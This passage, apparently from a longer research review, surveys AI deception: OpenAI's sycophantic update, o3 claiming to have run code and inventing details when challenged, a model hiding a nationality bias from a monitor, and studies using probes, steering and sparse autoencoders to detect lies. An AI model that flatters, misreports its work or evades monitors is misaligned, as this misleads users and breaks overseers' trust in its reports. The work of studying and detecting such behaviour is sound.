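OpenAI later explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It said that this, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. The update did well in the company's usual tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release.

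Williams and colleagues had described something very close to this five months earlier. The incident is good evidence that the problem can occur in a real product, but it isn't a clean test of the thumbs-up reward because OpenAI changed several things at once. A model can also flatter people without checking whether the praise is deserved, and the praise may still mislead them.

In other cases, models misstate their own work. In April 2025, the research organisation Transluce reported that an early version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run code when it had no means of doing so. In one conversation, it said it had used a laptop outside ChatGPT and copied the results. When users challenged such claims, it often defended them by making up more details.

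Transluce suggested that part of the problem was that o3, in later turns of a conversation, could see its previous answers but not the reasoning behind them. If a user then asked how it had reached an answer, the model had to either admit that it didn't know or make something up. It could therefore give a false account of its work without having access to the true one.

In its August 2025 report on the safety of GPT-5, OpenAI compared the model's rates of deception with o3's. When testers asked about images they had removed from the conversation, o3 confidently described the missing images 87 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for GPT-5. On programming tasks designed to test for this kind of deception, the rates were 47 per cent for o3 and 17 per cent for GPT-5. In ordinary conversations, OpenAI found signs of deception in 4.8 per cent of o3's answers and 2.1 per cent of GPT-5's.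 OpenAI has since replaced both models, so these rates don't describe its current ones.

To reduce the problem, OpenAI had given GPT-5 tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. This made honest reports worthwhile in those tasks, as enough returned items would in the shop. The method works only where the people giving the reward can tell that a task is impossible or the work is unfinished. The raters who approved faulty programs after ten minutes of testing could not have given that reward reliably.

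## Looking inside language models for truth, deception and lying

Researchers would like to recognise deception from a model's internal activity when nobody can tell from its answers that it has failed at a task. They could find three different things. A model that misleads people may still represent the truth, as a salesman may know that a car's gearbox is worn. It may also have an internal state that marks what it is about to do as deceptive. That state may be general, appearing in every kind of deception, from inventing a booking to bluffing in a game.

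Most of the studies train probes and report their success as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). For a probe meant to detect lies, the AUROC is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen honest answer. If two lies score 0.9 and 0.4, and two honest answers score 0.6 and 0.2, the lie scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. An AUROC near 0 means that the probe separates the two groups well but gives the honest answers the higher scores.

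### Whether the truth is still there

A probe for truth sometimes scores below 0.5 on a model that deceives. It is tempting to conclude that the model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, argues that this doesn't follow, using a simple game. The instructions give a language model a secret value, 0 or 1. A user then asks for the value, claiming to be either an ally or a rival. The model should tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite:

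| User | Secret value | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher trains a probe only on conversations with allies, labelling each one with the secret value. The prescribed answer always matches the secret value in these conversations, so she can't tell from the training data which of the two the probe detects. With rivals, the two are always opposite, so a probe that follows the prescribed answer will rank conversations backwards when she uses it to detect the truth. Any probe's AUROC for the truth and its AUROC for the prescribed answer add up to 1 with rivals.

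Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B, Google's open model, to play the game by rewarding it for telling allies the truth and for lying to rivals. The trained model lied to every rival in the evaluation. A probe trained only on allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 when tested for the truth with rivals at the model's last layer. A probe trained on both allies and rivals had an AUROC of 1.000. Both results come from three separately trained copies of the model. They show that the truth was readable inside the model even though it always lied to rivals. The mixed probe learned from about twice as many examples, including labelled lies, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating truth from the prescribed answer.

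This is less surprising than it may sound, because the model can't reliably report the wrong value without information about the right one. The same is true of the sender in Sahbane and colleagues' number game. The model's instructions also contained the secret value, so the probe may have detected a leftover copy of that text.

To test for such a copy, Jayabahu used a version in which the model had to work out the value. For example, one queue might hold 74 items and another 21, and the value would be 1 if the first queue was shorter. The probe could detect a stated value by the model's fourth layer, but it could not detect a calculated value in the first 16 layers and then detected it perfectly in later ones. The model had probably computed the value rather than copied it. But Jayabahu had instructed this model to deceive, and in one run it lied to rivals only 54.5 per cent of the time.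 Jayabahu also tried three times to train a model by reward to play this version, and each attempt failed.

Truth that a probe can read from a model's activity may also have little effect on what the model does. Jayabahu added the mixed probe's direction (the pattern of activity that the probe responds to) to the activity of the Gemma model that always lied. At the layers and strengths tested, at most two in 1,000 of its answers to rivals were then truthful. A larger change made a Qwen model tell rivals the truth 57 per cent of the time when the value was 1, but it may have just pushed the model towards answering "1". Jayabahu therefore claims only that the truth was readable, not that the model believed or used it.

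Training a new probe for each situation can also mislead researchers. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B several differently worded instructions to deceive rivals. For one wording, a new probe trained on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.080 on conversations with rivals, while a probe trained earlier on another wording had an AUROC of 0.986 on the same conversations. Both probes were perfect on conversations with allies. A researcher who had only the new probe might have concluded that this wording made the model lose track of the truth.

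### Signs that an agent is about to deceive

A model can represent the truth and contradict it without having any state that marks the answer as deceptive. In *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) looked for such a state in Qwen3-14B while it worked as an agent with tools and files. They gave it tasks with an obstacle, such as a broken tool or a missing file, but didn't tell it to deceive. The model reported the problem in some runs and hid it in others, for example by making up the missing file.

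The researchers found the step at which each run first became visibly honest or deceptive, and used only the activity from before that step. They trained a detector on 1,500 runs, half of them deceptive, and tested it on another 500. The detector compared the average activity in a new run with that in known honest and deceptive runs, and had an AUROC of 89.4 per cent. When they also left out the last seven steps before the first visibly honest or deceptive one, the AUROC was 90.4 per cent, although only long runs have that many steps to leave out. The average AUROC was barely above chance, at 51.2 per cent, when the detector used only the first step of a run, and 80.0 per cent when it used the first ten.

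Next, the researchers tried to change how runs ended. For each type of task, they subtracted the average activity in deceptive runs from the average in honest runs, then averaged these differences across the types. They added twice the result to the model's activity in the 264 test runs that the detector had flagged:

| Outcome without the change | Runs | Honest after it | Deceptive after it | Invalid after it |
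|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 216 | 121 | 88 | 7 |
| Honest | 48 | 35 | 13 | 0 |

The change turned 56.0 per cent of the deceptive runs honest, but also turned 13 honest runs deceptive. This is good evidence that the direction affects how a run ends, but weaker evidence that it represents deception, because, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, the labels record what the agent did and not what it intended.

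The direction might instead reflect how hard the agent found the task, or how determined it was to produce a result. An agent that keeps trying when a file is missing has more opportunities to invent one than an agent that stops early. The researchers did try to reduce the detector's reliance on differences between types of task. But they ran the agent without random sampling, so repeated runs of a scenario would normally give the same result. The honest and deceptive runs therefore probably came from different scenarios, and some may have been harder than others. The paper reports no comparison that controls for difficulty.

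One test would be to make the same change while the agent works on tasks it can complete. The agent should still report its successes if the direction represents honesty, but should start falsely reporting failure if it represents giving up.

### Features that other models have named

Researchers can also look for a marker of deception without first collecting examples of it. A *sparse autoencoder* breaks a model's activity into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at any time. Another language model then names each feature after the kind of text that activates it. A feature named "deception" is an obvious candidate for a general marker.

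DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, tested such features in a game based on *Secret Hitler*. A model reads a made-up record of the first rounds, in which it secretly leads the fascist side, and the other players demand to know its allegiance. If it tells the truth, it will probably lose. All 38 models lied at least once.

In a Gemma model, features labeled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation", among others, were inactive during most of the lies. Only a feature labeled as secrecy in interactions was reliably active. In Llama 3.3 70B, the researchers turned more than 100 deception-related features up or down, and none of the changes stopped the model from lying. The same method did stop the model from mentioning bananas when they turned down banana-related features.

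The study is preliminary, and some models played only two games. It is also better evidence that the features' names are unreliable than that the models lack an internal marker of deception. A feature that is active when a model reads about betrayal may not be active when the model itself misleads someone, and the feature labeled as secrecy may be part of such a marker.

DeLeeuw and colleagues had more success when they ignored the features' names. In a separate experiment on insider trading, patterns across all the features separated cases in which Llama made the trade from cases in which it refused. However, the features that differed most had names related to securities regulation and trade orders, so they may reflect the subject of the text more than any dishonesty.

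### One probe for many kinds of deception

If models have a general label for deception, a single good probe should recognise many kinds of it. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested this in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, using ten collections of honest and deceptive responses from Gemma 2 9B. To train a probe, they gave the model the same factual statements after instructions to be honest or deceptive, and the probe learned to tell the two cases apart. They left out the end of each statement so that the probe couldn't rely on whether it was true.

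A standard probe of this kind had an average AUROC of 0.689. The researchers then trained probes with many other instructions, including a pair for each of 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and hoaxes. The best single probe, chosen on a separate sample, averaged 0.721. Choosing the best specialised probe for each collection raised the average to 0.797, but this figure is inflated because the researchers chose those probes after seeing the results.

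For a fairer test, Natarajan and colleagues generated new examples of each kind of deception. In eight cases, the probe for a given kind was among the best three of the 16 at detecting it, whereas chance would give about three such cases. Different kinds of deception therefore seem to leave somewhat different traces. But the scores of several probes, including those for evasion, forgery and white lies, rose and fell closely together, and many probes could detect the same kinds. They suggest that the probes partly detect a shared signal of deceptive intent.

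The probes may detect something narrower than intent. When the probes were trained, the model didn't choose its words or mislead anyone, so the probes learned to recognise an instruction to deceive. The wording of the instructions also affected the probes' success more than anything else the researchers varied. It accounted for 70.6 per cent of the variation among 2,000 probes, compared with 2.5 per cent for the choice of factual statements.

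### When a model plays a character

A model told to play a flat-earther says false things because it is following instructions. In ordinary conversation, being truthful and following instructions usually go together, so a probe could learn to detect either. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, separated the two. They had three models play 15 characters, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and asked yes-or-no questions that each character would get wrong. They also collected the true answers the models gave as ordinary assistants.

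In their first test, every false answer followed instructions to play a character and every true one followed ordinary instructions, so a probe could succeed by recognising the instructions. The researchers then put both answers after the same character's instructions. In a further test, only the false answer followed an instruction about format. For example, the model had to add 7 and 6 and reply in square brackets, and the probe compared "(13)" with "[11]". The table gives the AUROC of five probes for true answers on Llama 3.3 70B:

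| What the probe learned from | Different instructions | Same character | False answer follows the format |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same request | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| The researchers' new training data | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

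All but one of the earlier probes did worse than chance on the format test, which suggests they had partly learned to detect obedience. The new probe was trained on simple facts, their negations, and questions with instructions to answer wrongly. Truth and obedience conflicted in those questions, so the probe had to distinguish them. Von Klinski and colleagues expect it could still fail because of other confusions they haven't thought of.

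The new probe detected truth very well in these tests, but that doesn't make it a lie detector. The researchers define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model would consistently say as its ordinary assistant self. By this definition, a model that plays a flat-earther at a user's request is lying, even though the user knows it is a performance. A probe for true statements would presumably also miss the salesman's remark about the engine, because the remark is true.

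### A possible signature of lying

The boldest claim for a general marker is in Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*. The idea is that a model lying about something it knows has to handle both the truth and the lie, so its activity should be more complicated than when it is merely wrong. Nyoma measures this with *residual rank*,

RR = 1 − (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σ₈) / (σ₁ + σ₂ + σ₃ + …),

where each σ measures how strongly the activity varies along one direction, starting with the largest. If the eight largest make up 84 per cent of the total, the residual rank is 0.16.

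Nyoma trained one copy of GPT-2, a small early language model, to answer questions wrongly after a trigger word and correctly otherwise. Another copy learned only the wrong answers. Both copies gave the same wrong answers, but the average residual rank was 0.165 in the first and 0.077 in the second. Nyoma concludes that the measure detects conflict with facts the model has learned, not error. But only the first copy's questions contained the trigger, and extra words can raise the residual rank by themselves.

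Nyoma also asked two Qwen models and Phi-3-mini to give false answers as part of a story. All 92 lies had a higher residual rank than the honest answer to the same question. The same was true of all 35 lies that models made up themselves in a bluffing game. Telling the models to hide their lies did not make the lies harder to detect.

Another set of probes gives better evidence of a general label. To compare models with different internal structures, Nyoma described each model's activity by how similar it was to the same model's activity on 48 neutral prompts. Probes trained on lies in one family of models had an average AUROC of 0.933 in other families. When the kind of lie also changed, from story to bluff or the reverse, the average was 0.821. In one Qwen model, a probe trained on English lies detected lies perfectly in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German.

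In all these comparisons, however, the model had instructions to say or imply something false in only one case, so the probes may have detected those instructions. Nyoma checked whether length explained the results by adding repeated filler to the honest prompts. Probes could still distinguish the lies within a Qwen model, but when a probe trained on Qwen was tested on Phi-3, its AUROC fell from 0.96 to nearly 0. Filler also adds length without much variety, whereas instructions to tell a story or bluff add both. Nyoma did not run a test like von Klinski and colleagues' test with the same character, which removes this kind of difference. Some probes that had looked good failed that test.

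Altering the models' activity didn't support a simple marker of deception either. Adding the lying direction during honest answers didn't produce a plausible lie in any of eight cases, and subtracting it during lies didn't restore the truth in any of eight. Nyoma concludes that deception can be read from these models' activity but not controlled through this direction. The largest model had seven billion weights, so these findings may not hold for much larger models.

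### Why a certain case of deception is hard to find

To test any of these detectors, researchers need examples they can confidently call deceptive or honest. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that there aren't enough yet. They are interested in strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. To label a case as strategic, researchers have to know something about what the system believes and wants.

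Some deception may just be habit. In one experiment, a model summarised loan applications and earned more reward when applicants of certain nationalities succeeded, but a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically. The summaries alone don't show whether it was planning to hide its bias from the monitor or whether training had given it a habit of writing harshly about those applicants.

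In other cases, the model may not be trying to fool anyone. In a widely used test of honesty, a model is told that it guards a secret facility under the White House and must hide a break-in from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that all was well, but added stage directions about its rigid posture and steady voice. The reply would count as dishonest on this test, although Gemini may have been writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would probably write prompts like those in this test, it often answered that an AI safety researcher would.

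Instructions can also change what a model takes to be true. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, they found it very hard to get the model to say otherwise. They did not see this effect when they told it to *pretend* to be Qwen. If Gemini's belief about its identity had changed, it was being honest when it claimed to be Qwen.

Smith and colleagues think these problems are harder for language models than for animals. An observer can usually guess that an animal wants food or safety, then work out from its behaviour what it believes. With a language model, both the beliefs and the goals are uncertain. A chatbot also produces only words, so an observer can't compare what it says with what it does, as they could with a person. Agents like the one in Li and colleagues' experiment do allow this comparison, because an agent's report about a file can contradict what it did with the file.

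Even a perfect set of examples might not reveal a general marker of deception, because there may not be one. Smith and colleagues compare deception to a *discovered attack* in chess, a move that uncovers an attack by another piece. A chess program may play many discovered attacks without representing them internally, because each one results from its search for a good move. The shop's program likewise lied without an internal category that grouped its lies together.

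### States that a model can put into words

Deception would be much easier to establish if the model described its intentions. Smith and colleagues regard a written plan to deceive as generally unambiguous, and note that the most sophisticated examples they know of all involved written reasoning. But if researchers relied only on such plans, they would label every deception without a written plan as honest. A detector trained on those labels might learn only to recognise the language of plotting.

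A model can sometimes report an internal state that it hasn't written down. In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added the activity associated with a concept to a model's own, then asked whether the model noticed an unusual thought. Under the best conditions, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and identified the concept about 20 per cent of the time. The experiment wasn't about deception and later models may do better, but it suggests that a model can have an internal state that it can't report. A model's denial that it was deceiving anyone may therefore be wrong, even if the model is trying to be honest.

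### Why honest answers can't be guaranteed by rewarding answers

Developers could instead try to train a model to report honestly what it knows, including things they can't check. This is the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, state it formally. If a question asks for the value of some variable Y, the honest answer is the value y that the agent considers most likely:

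P_A(Y = y | o) ≥ P_A(Y = ŷ | o) for every other value ŷ,

where P_A stands for the agent's own probabilities and o is what it observes. An honest answer can therefore be false if the agent is mistaken.

They give the example of a system that learns to judge whether computer programs are correct, with an engineer checking its answers. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 60 of the training programs are sound, 30 have faults that the engineer notices and 10 have faults that she misses. She would mark 90 answers correct from a system that honestly reports every fault, and all 100 from a system that predicts her judgement. Friedl and colleagues prove that when an evaluator makes mistakes that the agent can learn to predict, every fully capable agent will copy the evaluator's judgement instead of being honest. The students who approved faulty programs in Wen and colleagues' experiment made mistakes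 of this kind.

Now suppose developers remove the 10 programs with hidden faults. The engineer is right about the remaining 90, so both systems get full credit. They give different answers only after training, when a program has a fault that the engineer would miss. Friedl and colleagues' impossibility theorem covers this situation. If the evaluator is always right during training but would be wrong in some other conditions, training that doesn't favour one fully capable agent over another may produce the one that copies the evaluator.

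The theorem makes the strong assumptions that a fully capable agent chooses the best policy under every possible change to its environment, is never wrong about what it observes, and divides the world into the same variables as the developers, so that agent and developers always understand each other's questions. Its most important assumption is that training favours neither the honest agent nor the dishonest one. Real training favours some solutions over others, as it did for the network that predicted orbits without finding the law of gravitation, and it might favour honesty. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee of honesty, but it does not show that dishonesty is likely.

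It also does not rule out methods that use a system's internal activity as well as its answers. Such methods could distinguish an agent that reports faults from one that predicts the engineer's judgement, even when both give the same answers. But a probe trained only on programs that the engineer judges correctly would have the same problem as Jayabahu's probe trained only on allies, because the engineer's judgement would always match the truth. To tell the two apart, developers would need examples in which the engineer is wrong and somebody else knows it.
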